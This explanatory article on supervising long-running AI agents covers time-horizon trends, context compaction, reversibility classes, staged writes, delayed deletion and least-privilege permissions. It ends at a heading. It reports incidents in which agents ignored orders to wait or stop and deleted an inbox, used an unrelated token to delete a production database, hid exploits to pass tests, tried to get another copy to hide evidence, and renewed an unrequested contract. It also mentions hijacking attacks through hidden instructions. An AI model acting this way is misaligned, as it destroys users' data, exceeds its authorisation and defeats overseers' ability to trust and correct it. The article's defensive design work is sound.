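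The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the 1.1 suite gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

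A company can't learn from any of this how long its own agent can work reliably on its own tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those ratios are rough because they depend on converting scores from one benchmark into horizons on another. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so a company is better off with a record of its own agent's successes and failures.

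### How errors compound

Long tasks are harder partly because they give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it would complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

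Now add a review after every 10 steps. A block of 10 steps is free of errors 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time, which leaves 9.6% of blocks faulty. If the review repairs 80% of those, 1.9% stay faulty. The chance that all ten blocks end up correct is 0.981¹⁰, or about 82%. In general, with a review every *k* steps that repairs a share *r* of faulty blocks, it is:

(1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *pᵏ*))^(*n*/*k*)

Under the formula, a single review after all 100 steps would give 87%, which is better than ten reviews, if it also repaired 80% of faulty runs. The single review does better because the formula assumes a reviewer can fix a long faulty run as easily as a short one. A final review has to repair 72% of faulty runs to match the ten shorter reviews, and by then a mistake at step 3 may have spoiled 97 later steps. The best interval between reviews therefore depends on how much a reviewer can find and fix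 in one review.

Independence is a strong assumption, and real agents violate it in ways that can make long runs either more or less likely to succeed. GPT-5 got the same result every time on two-thirds of the two-hour tasks it was tested on. If its failures were random, it would have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on nearly all of them, so its failures cluster in particular tasks. Clustering makes a long run more likely to succeed than it would be if every task had the average reliability. If half the tasks have 99.9% reliability per step and half have 98.1%, the average is still 99%, but 53% of 100-step runs finish without error, compared with 37% when every task is at 99%.

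Other dependencies increase the risk. An agent that misreads the request at step 2 may do the next 98 steps correctly for the wrong job. Reviews aren't independent either, since a reviewer who misses one kind of mistake will probably miss it again in the next block. But agents often notice a failed test and fix the cause, so an error doesn't always spoil the result. The calculation shows how quickly small risks build up and how much review can help, but it isn't useful for predicting how often a particular agent will succeed.

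### What a long run outlasts

Some problems begin suddenly, when the run outlasts something it depends on. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) compares the length of the task with four intervals.

| Interval | What happens when the task outlasts it | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Early instructions and results drop out | Keep plans, decisions and results in files |
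| Process lifetime: how long one session or program runs | Anything the agent hasn't saved disappears | Refuse to end a session until the agent has saved its state |
| Attention interval: how long a person is away | The agent has to wait or decide alone | Record the person's earlier answers, and escalate a fixed class of decisions |
| Failure interval: how long until some component breaks | The run stalls | Detect the failure from outside and restart, up to a limit |

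Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce tested their design on a ten-day job in which the agent had to reproduce a published result about training AI models. A person checked on it once a day. The main session woke 211 times and lost its context 47 times, so the agent had to recover its place from its files almost five times for each daily check. The agent reproduced the result. Because this was one run with no comparison, it shows that such a design can work but not how much each part contributed.

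In many long runs, the first problem is the limited size of the context window. When the text gets close to the limit, the harness can replace older material with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can keep the gist of the work but leave out a restriction mentioned only once, at the start. This risk grows with each new summary. If each one had a 98% chance of keeping a given instruction, the instruction would have only a 39% chance of surviving 47 summaries.

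An agent can also drift from its goal while the original request is still in view. Suppose you ask for a faster web page. The agent finds a slow test, starts repairing the test suite, and by the evening is reorganising code you never mentioned. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, so a reviewer has to compare the work with the request, not with the previous step. Nijkamp and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents drifted further as the task got longer. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing better material for the context doesn't solve this by itself, because it improves the input to each step without providing a way to detect drift.

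A long run can produce more than anyone will read. In the Salesforce design, the agent's main session reads at most forty lines of any log, other sessions summarise the rest, and the person sees a summary of those summaries. This makes daily supervision possible but can hide evidence of a mistake, so the design passes escalations and decisions to stop an experiment upward in full.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

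In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, let an agent access her email. The agent was built on the open-source platform OpenClaw and ran on a Mac mini. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. It began deleting messages anyway. Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she ordered it to stop three times, more urgently each time, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

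Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The second account better fits one command in the screenshots, which targeted everything older than 15 February except what was on a list to keep.

Yue blamed compaction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but she said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction to wait. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she also told other users she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since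 those were new.

The weeks of testing were falsely reassuring because the test inbox was too small to trigger the failure. A realistic trial has to be long enough to force at least one compaction, and preferably several. An approval gate on deletion would also have kept working after the agent lost the instruction to wait.

### Oversight for long runs

#### Constraints outside the context

An instruction that matters for the whole run needs to be stored where compaction can't remove it, such as in a file that the harness reloads at the start of every session. The Salesforce agent reread its saved state, the person's earlier decisions and the current plan after every reset. Rereading an instruction keeps the agent from forgetting it but doesn't ensure that the agent follows it.

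A small failure in the ten-day run shows the difference. One of the agent's helper sessions stopped while the job it was watching was still running, which could leave expensive hardware idle. The agent added a rule against this to every helper's written instructions. The failure happened again, so the rule became a guard in the harness that prevented a session from ending while its job was running. After that, the problem did not recur.

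#### Milestones and plan review

A milestone is an intermediate result that someone can test before the agent continues. In a database migration, one milestone could be to copy the customer table and show that both versions have the same number of rows. "Make progress on the migration" isn't a milestone because no one can test it. Milestones divide a long run into the short blocks used in the compounding calculation, and a failed test shows roughly where the problem began.

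Nijkamp and colleagues divided their job into five phases, with a check between phases. Every experiment also had a written hypothesis, criteria for success, a rule for stopping early and a cap on resources, all fixed before it began. Fixing the criteria in advance matters because an agent that sets them afterwards can choose ones its result already meets.

An agent can pass a test without doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon rises from 11 hours to over 270 if METR accepts every pass at face value. Tests are also hard to write for work that requires judgment, where models are weaker. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Someone who knows the subject has to read the results of that kind of work.

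Plan review catches mistakes before the agent has built anything on them. In the ten-day run, a separate model session with no memory of the conversation read the plans and evidence before major experiments and claims. In 30 reviews, it made 7 critical findings. In one case, it found that the agent could satisfy the automatic checker for a planned set of tasks without solving them, and the agent rebuilt the set. The fresh context helps because the reviewer hasn't already accepted the agent's assumptions. But a reviewer built on a similar model may miss the same mistakes, so a person should still read the plans where a mistake would be serious.

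A plan also goes out of date as the agent learns more. In one case, three helper sessions working alone failed to speed up a training process that took 958 seconds per step. The main session then wrote six ranked hypotheses and sent another helper new directions every thirty minutes, and the time fell to 180 seconds. The added direction may not explain all of the improvement, because the last helper also had a better starting point.

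#### Limits on time and spending

A budget stops a run even when nobody is watching. If the most capable model costs $50 an hour and the budget is $1,000, the agent can use it for at most 20 hours. Nijkamp and colleagues made their budget last longer by giving most of the work to cheaper models and moving a task to a stronger model only after the task had failed review twice. The run used 2,215 of the 3,000 graphics-processor hours permitted. They also limited restarts so that a broken agent couldn't start over indefinitely.

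Each unit of length needs its own limit. A cap on running time keeps an agent that goes wrong on Friday evening from working all weekend, and a cap on steps restrains a fast agent that could take thousands of them in an hour. Neither cap would have done much for Yue, whose agent kept deleting through three minutes of orders to stop, but a limit of ten deletions per session would have helped. These limits apply whether the work is good or bad, so an agent that reaches one should stop and report what it has finished, and a person can then decide whether to extend it.

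#### Review of whole sessions

Some failures are visible only in the full record of a run. In its intermediate submissions to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits meant to reveal information about a task's hidden tests, but someone who checked only the final answer would have seen a pass.

Few people can read hundreds of sessions from start to finish. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and adds others that staff notice. Several people then check the flagged runs before METR settles the score. This is practical for long runs, but the reviewers never see a cheat that both the software and the staff miss.

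Agents may also interfere with the record. While monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The harness should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it, since a summary written by the agent may leave out what a reviewer needs to see.

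## Which actions can be undone

Reviewing a finished session is of limited use if the agent has already done something that can't be undone. Whether an action is reversible depends on the action, the means of recovery and the person who has to use them. For example, someone who has a backup and the right to restore from it can reverse a file deletion, but a colleague who can't open the backup would need help.

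Whether even closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, typed drafts into web forms, closed the tabs and tried to recover the text. In the versions they tested, reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered a draft from a rich-text editor. If the page saved a copy after every keystroke, the text was recoverable in all three.

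### Conditions, classes and scores

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the earlier state in full.
- Whoever has to undo the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An activity log might record every value an agent overwrote, but it doesn't let anyone restore those values or recall a sent email.

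They derive five classes from these conditions. The examples come from tools they tested, most of them for Git, a system programmers use to keep versions of their code.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Listing the changes a programmer has selected for the next version | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Saving the selected changes as a new version | Act, then notify |
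| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the selection of changes | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Running a command that overwrites data in a database | Never without explicit authorisation |

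Creating a table is only R2 because deleting it can leave behind a small internal table, which the owner has to accept. Clearing a selection is R3 because Git may not have a record of which parts of a file the programmer had selected. An action takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4.

An action's class can depend on the recovery method. The command that overwrites data takes effect before the tool returns, so the database's own undo command comes too late. Waghmare and Sufi could restore the old values when they had saved them first. The classes also don't measure harm, since a compensable action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it.

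*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agent actions into four classes to study what happens when users change their minds during a run. "Idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. (Programmers normally use the word for any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice, including deleting a file.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions have only an acceptable substitute for an inverse, and irreversible actions have neither. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner can't remove the consequences of an action already taken, because it can't unsend a delivered email. Developers can reduce those consequences only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancel function to a booking service or leaving irreversible steps until last. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions,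 so its usefulness depends on how well each action is classified.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. For each tool, a person writes down how to undo it and gives a weight *w* for their confidence in that route. An exact inverse scores *w*. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a time limit, scores *w* while the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensating action scores *w*(1 − *loss*), where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions and external side effects score 0. The score for a series of actions is the lowest score of any step:

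score = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

Suppose an agent wants to change a seat and buy a ticket. The seat can be changed back, so that step scores 0.95. The customer can cancel the ticket for a fee, with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so that step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. POLAR gives the pair the lower score, 0.72, and refuses it because the threshold is 0.80. Using the minimum prevents harmless steps from offsetting a dangerous one. With an average, nine perfectly reversible steps and one irreversible step would score 0.9 and pass.

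| Situation | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | R0 | Idempotent | Not scored |
| An exact undo exists | R1 | Reversible | Up to 1 |
| A later action can offset the effect | R2 | Compensable | Reduced by the loss |
| Recovery needs somebody else | R3 | No separate class | No separate tier |
| No recovery exists | R4 | Irreversible | 0 |
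| The agent has emailed an outsider | R4 | Compensable, by sending a correction | 0 |

A precise score can still be wrong. Kang and colleagues describe POLAR's recovery route as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work. They tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, and the largest model's score in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Those scores don't measure prevented harm, so the gate may still have been worth using. But an agent that refuses every action that is hard to reverse isn't much use, because customers often ask for such actions.

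### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

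The agent needed an access token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway commands. Railway carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its action is weak evidence of the cause, but this one fits the events.

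Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. He restored the newest backup he could use, which was three months old and lacked every booking and customer added since. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

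The deleted data could be recovered. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure and similar events, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab also says the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups "look unavailable", whereas Crane, writing before the recovery, believed they were gone. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive said it took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

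A copy of the database therefore existed all weekend, but Crane couldn't reach it and didn't know whether it existed. Railway could restore the data in half an hour, but Crane couldn't reverse the deletion himself. On the five-class scale, the deletion was R3 for him because recovery needed another organisation, but on Saturday he had to plan as if it were R4. Recovering the data on Sunday also didn't undo the disruption at the rental counters on Saturday morning.

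On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same API command and asked for any snapshot Railway might have (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If the disaster backups also covered that volume, as Abdelwahab's description suggests, the data may have been as recoverable as Crane's. When customers can't restore data themselves, recovery may depend on whether the right person at the provider looks into it.

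Before the incident, Railway delayed deletions for 48 hours when a customer made them on its website, but not when a program made them through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week later, announces that the delay now also covers the API. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

### Ways to keep actions reversible

Most agents cannot undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found some form of rollback in only 27. Some of those 27 only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

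#### Snapshots before acting

A snapshot is a copy of whatever the action is about to change.

1. The harness works out what the action will affect and copies it.
2. It confirms that the copy is complete and stores it where the action can't reach it.
3. The agent acts.
4. If the result is wrong, someone writes the copy back.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an action counts as restorable only once the harness has confirmed the copy. If copying fails, the action keeps its original class and may need approval.

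If someone restores the files an agent changed but not the agent's context, the agent may continue as though its changes were still there. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore describes a system that restores the context and the environment together. The system also keeps notes on the abandoned attempt so that the agent may avoid repeating it.

Restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's work. Suppose an agent rewrites a paragraph, a colleague then corrects a different paragraph, and you restore the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removes the agent's mistake, but also the colleague's correction. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files and three ways of undoing an agent's edit.

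| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

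All four files gave the same results. The merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to identify who made each change. When both changed the same line, a person has to decide. The same problem appeared in a database. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but it also erased the new row. A test that checks only whether the earlier state was restored would pass.

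These were small files edited by one writer at a time. It would be harder to restore a busy database while many people are writing to it.

#### Staged writes

With staged writes, the agent works on a copy and nothing takes effect until the end. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system.

1. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy. If the agent reads the file again, it sees the changed version, so it can continue working.
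2. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the action in an outbox.
3. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the whole set of changes and messages together, including where their contents came from.
4. If the set passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking all of an agent's staged changes together, before they take effect, can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one case, an agent ran a cleanup command in a folder where it had permission to work. Only the staged result showed that the command would delete more files than the policy allowed.

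Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Adaptations of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 too late. Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the workflows around the kinds of violation Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, and Cordon could still miss other kinds of mistake.

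Staging also has limits when the agent needs a real answer. The agent can draft a message and wait, but it can't learn whether a hotel has a room without contacting the hotel. Once Cordon releases a message, it can't take the message back.

#### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion leaves time between the order to delete data and its destruction. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains how Railway does this.

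1. Railway marks the volume with the time at which it will delete it.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits 48 hours, or until someone cancels.
4. If someone cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume. If nobody does, it destroys the data.

The delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the team has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to stop it, and perhaps nobody will be reading email over the weekend. The agent also must not be able to skip the delay. Abdelwahab's published code deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks certain details. It would be safer to wait by default unless an authorized person asks for immediate deletion.

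The system also has to show that the deletion is pending. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw a volume still on Railway's list, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily do the same, or try a more drastic command.

A delay protects only against the kind of deletion it intercepts. In May 2026, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help on the company's forum after a command inside a database erased its contents (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The volume was intact, so Railway's delay didn't apply. A reply explained that the safeguards that saved PocketOS didn't cover commands inside the database. The customer had to try to reconstruct the data from the database's own logs.

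#### Compensating actions

Some actions have to take effect immediately, such as reserving the last room in a hotel. For these, developers can prepare a compensating action that offsets the effect later. The usual method is the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on, each of which takes effect at once and has its own compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃. If *T*₄ fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

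*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

The order in which an agent undoes its actions matters because later actions may depend on earlier ones. If an agent books a hotel and then adds an airport transfer to that booking, it should cancel the transfer before the hotel.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines sagas with staging. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The agent makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, but the system holds the email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and deletes the email, so the traveller doesn't receive a confirmation for a cancelled trip.

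Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether holding is necessary by running 500 trials in which the system should have stopped an email because something else had gone wrong. Compensation alone let 400 emails out. Saving the agent's state and retrying let out 200, because the retries sent messages again. Holding the emails let out none, and all 500 legitimate emails in a parallel test still arrived. But when the team mislabelled the emails as not needing to be held, 300 got out. Holding therefore depends on someone correctly identifying irreversible actions in advance.

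Compensation can fail, or it can succeed too late to prevent the action's consequences. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where a consequence outlives the cancelled action. For example, an agent might cancel an order an hour after placing it, when the supplier has already bought the materials. The agent's records would show the cancellation but not the supplier's purchase.

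Users also change their minds, and the agent must then decide how much to undo. In Zhai and colleagues' method, it goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. If the agent books a flight at step 5 and you then decide to take the train instead, it keeps steps 1 to 4, cancels the flight and replans from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps.

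#### Approval gates for what remains

That leaves actions that nobody can copy, stage, delay or offset well enough, such as a final payment or a message to a customer. These need an approval gate, which moves the decision to someone who may know more than the agent, although the action still can't be undone.

The person approving an action needs to see what it will affect. The request in the PocketOS case identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so an approver couldn't have known from it whether the volume held test data or the live database. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. In Chen and colleagues' system, an approval covers one action and one destination for a limited time, so an agent can't use permission for one email to send ten.

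### Why nothing undoes a disclosure

Suppose an agent emails your customer list to the wrong company. Restoring a snapshot doesn't help, because you never lost your own files. Deleting the sent message from the server, even immediately, doesn't erase the other company's copy or what its staff remember. You can ask the company to delete the list, but you can't verify that it did. Staging the email or requiring approval helps only before it is sent.

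Some disclosures are easier to limit than others. If an agent posts a password, you can prevent its misuse by changing it before anyone uses it, but you can't change a person's medical history. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the message, and don't let a company lower the class by keeping a backup.

An agent can also disclose data while reading. To open a web page, it sends a request to somebody else's server, and the address can contain private data. A rule that lets an agent read anything but requires approval for every change would miss this. In Waghmare and Sufi's software, once an agent has read data, a session guard treats any later action that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

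### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers already supply hints with many tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. These hints cannot indicate whether an action can be compensated for. When the researchers translated the hints into classes, 118 of the 481 comparable tools received a different class from the one in the registry.

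They then replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see where their software would have stopped the agent to get approval. Some runs contained attacks that used hidden instructions to try to hijack the agent. They could connect 29 of the 47 successful attacks to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
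| Ask before every change, never before reading | 18 | 1,895 |
| Classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

Eleven more attacks were caught with nine more requests, all because web pages were treated as a possible way for data to leave. When the researchers counted opening a page as ordinary reading, the number of attacks caught fell back to 18. The experiment is therefore better evidence for watching web access than for the five classes. A simple read/write rule that treated web access the same way might have done as well.

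The researchers had hoped the classes would reduce interruptions, but the classes didn't do that either. Both rules would have triggered about 1.6 requests per harmless run. The session guard would have interrupted about 85% of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded (all but 119).

A replay can't show what would have happened after the agent stopped for approval. A person might have approved the attacker's action or refused a useful one, and the agent might have tried another route. The recordings also come from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All 29 attacks would have been stopped for approval, but these are only the attacks that the researchers could trace.

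The classifications are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. These figures don't measure accuracy, because Sufi is one of the two researchers behind the registry and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Some disagreements came from unclear rules, for example about whether an automatic notification to other people counts as a disclosure, or who would have to carry out the recovery.

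The disagreement was greatest over tools that the registry calls restorable, the highest class in which an agent may change things without asking. The sample included all 31 of these tools, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools in the whole sample. Saving a version in Git is one of the registry's restorable actions, but if the programmer was in the middle of merging two versions, the documented undo brought back the files without Git's record of the unfinished merge. Before a company lets an agent use a tool without approval because someone can undo the result, it should have that person try the undo on a realistic copy.

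## What an agent is permitted to reach

An agent can't delete a database it can't reach. Limiting its access therefore guards against both the agent's own mistakes and attackers, even when nobody has kept a backup.

### The parts of a permission

"The agent can use our accounting system" sounds like one permission, but it leaves five things open.

| Part | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
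| Tool | The accounting program's search function | A command line that can run any program |
| Resource | The folder of March invoices | All the company's accounts |
| Operation | Read | Read, change and delete |
| Identity | The agent's own account, acting for one named bookkeeper | The bookkeeper's login |
| Duration | Until the task ends | Until somebody remembers to revoke it |

Each operation a login allows applies to every folder it covers, so a login with three operations and 200 folders grants 600 permissions. An agent that only has to read the March folder needs one of them.

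A permission can specify all five parts and still allow the wrong action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a contract that nobody asked for. None of the five parts records what a payment is for, so OpenAI recommends a separate approval for any new commitment.

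### Intended and actual access

An agent's actual access is everything it could do if it tried, which may be much more than the person who set it up thinks it can reach. The PocketOS agent's settings, for example, would not have shown the token it found, or that a token meant for managing web domains could also delete data.

An inventory of an agent's access has to include the files, services and networks it can touch, and anything it can reach through them. OpenAI's guide suggests also working out the most consequential action the agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. For example, an agent that drafts replies to customers for a person to approve may have read the customer records before anyone reviews its draft. It could then disclose those records through any other route open to it, which would be worse than writing a bad draft.

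### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the classic rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. The rule mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it makes sense even for a program that nobody suspects of malice.

An agent that runs under its user's login usually breaks this rule. A bookkeeper's login has to cover everything the bookkeeper might do in a year, including payroll and tax returns, but an agent that sorts the March invoices needs almost none of that access. A bookkeeper sorting invoices has no reason to open the payroll file, but an agent might open it because it turned up in a search. In the Kiro outage, the agent also had the permissions of the engineer who ran it.

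*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines an agent's agency as what it can perceive and affect, but counts a new tool or data source as extra agency only if it expands what the agent can accomplish on the task at hand. This definition is sensible for designing a useful agent, but it leaves out the unneeded access that least privilege would remove. For example, giving an invoice-sorting agent access to payroll adds a lot of risk but no agency, because payroll data doesn't help it sort invoices. A measure of permission breadth therefore has to include access that the agent doesn't need for its task.

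Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A backup program copies the same folders every night, so its needs are easy to list. A coding agent asked to fix a bug may need one file or thirty, and perhaps a software library from the internet, and nobody knows what it will need until it starts. Its operator can grant broad access at the start, which defeats the purpose of least privilege, or grant little and let the agent ask for more.

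### Codex's two settings

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with little access and asks when it needs more. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that the user chooses separately. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do when it runs a command, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval.

Codex has three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, it can inspect files but not change them. In `workspace-write`, it can also edit files and run commands in the project folder, with network access off unless the user turns it on. `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox.

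The approval policy can be `on-request`, which makes Codex ask when it wants to go beyond the sandbox, or `never`. A third, granular form keeps some kinds of approval request and automatically refuses the rest. Older guides mention `untrusted`, under which Codex asked before running any command outside a list of known safe ones. OpenAI retired that policy on 20 August 2026. Five days later, Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, found that the official documentation still listed it, although Codex would no longer start with it.

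Two of the combinations that OpenAI documents show how the settings can move in opposite directions:

| | Automated check of a project | Everyday programming |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | `read-only` | `workspace-write` |
| Approval policy | `never` | `on-request` |
| What Codex does without asking | Reads files | Reads files, edits them and runs commands in the project folder |
| When it asks | Never | Before editing files elsewhere or using the network |

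The programming agent has more reach than the automated check, but it also has more check-ins, so neither is more autonomous overall. A user can also change one setting without changing the other. Switching the automated check to `on-request` lets Codex ask to make an edit but doesn't enlarge its sandbox. Safin and Balta describe an agent, much like the automated check, that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It runs with almost no human involvement because it can't alter any official record.

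The settings are separate, but changing one can change the effect of the other. Under `on-request`, Codex asks for approval to go outside the sandbox, so a bigger sandbox means fewer requests. Crosley points out that with `danger-full-access` there is no sandbox to leave and the network is open, which removes both of the documented examples of when Codex would ask. Someone who picks full access with `on-request`, expecting to approve every risky command, could get very few requests. Codex would still ask for some other reasons, such as a rule the user has written for a particular command.

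OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a more fine-grained system, still in beta, in which the user writes rules for particular folders and websites. One such set of rules lets Codex edit a project, blocks it from reading the files where programmers often keep passwords, and lets it contact only a few named sites. A rule for a folder overrides a rule for the folder that contains it.

However, these profiles don't combine with the older sandbox setting. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older setting, Codex normally follows that setting and ignores the profile. One forgotten line in another file could therefore keep a user's carefully written profile from ever taking effect. Administrators can prevent this by making the profiles compulsory.

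The profiles also apply only to commands that Codex runs on the user's computer. If Codex is connected to a customer database on another company's servers, a rule about local folders doesn't restrict what it does there. Codex always asks before using a connected tool that the tool's developer has labelled destructive, but this depends on the developer labelling it correctly.

OpenAI restricts its own staff's use of Codex more than the product requires. The internal configuration it has published rules out full access and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar site.

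### Meta's Rule of Two

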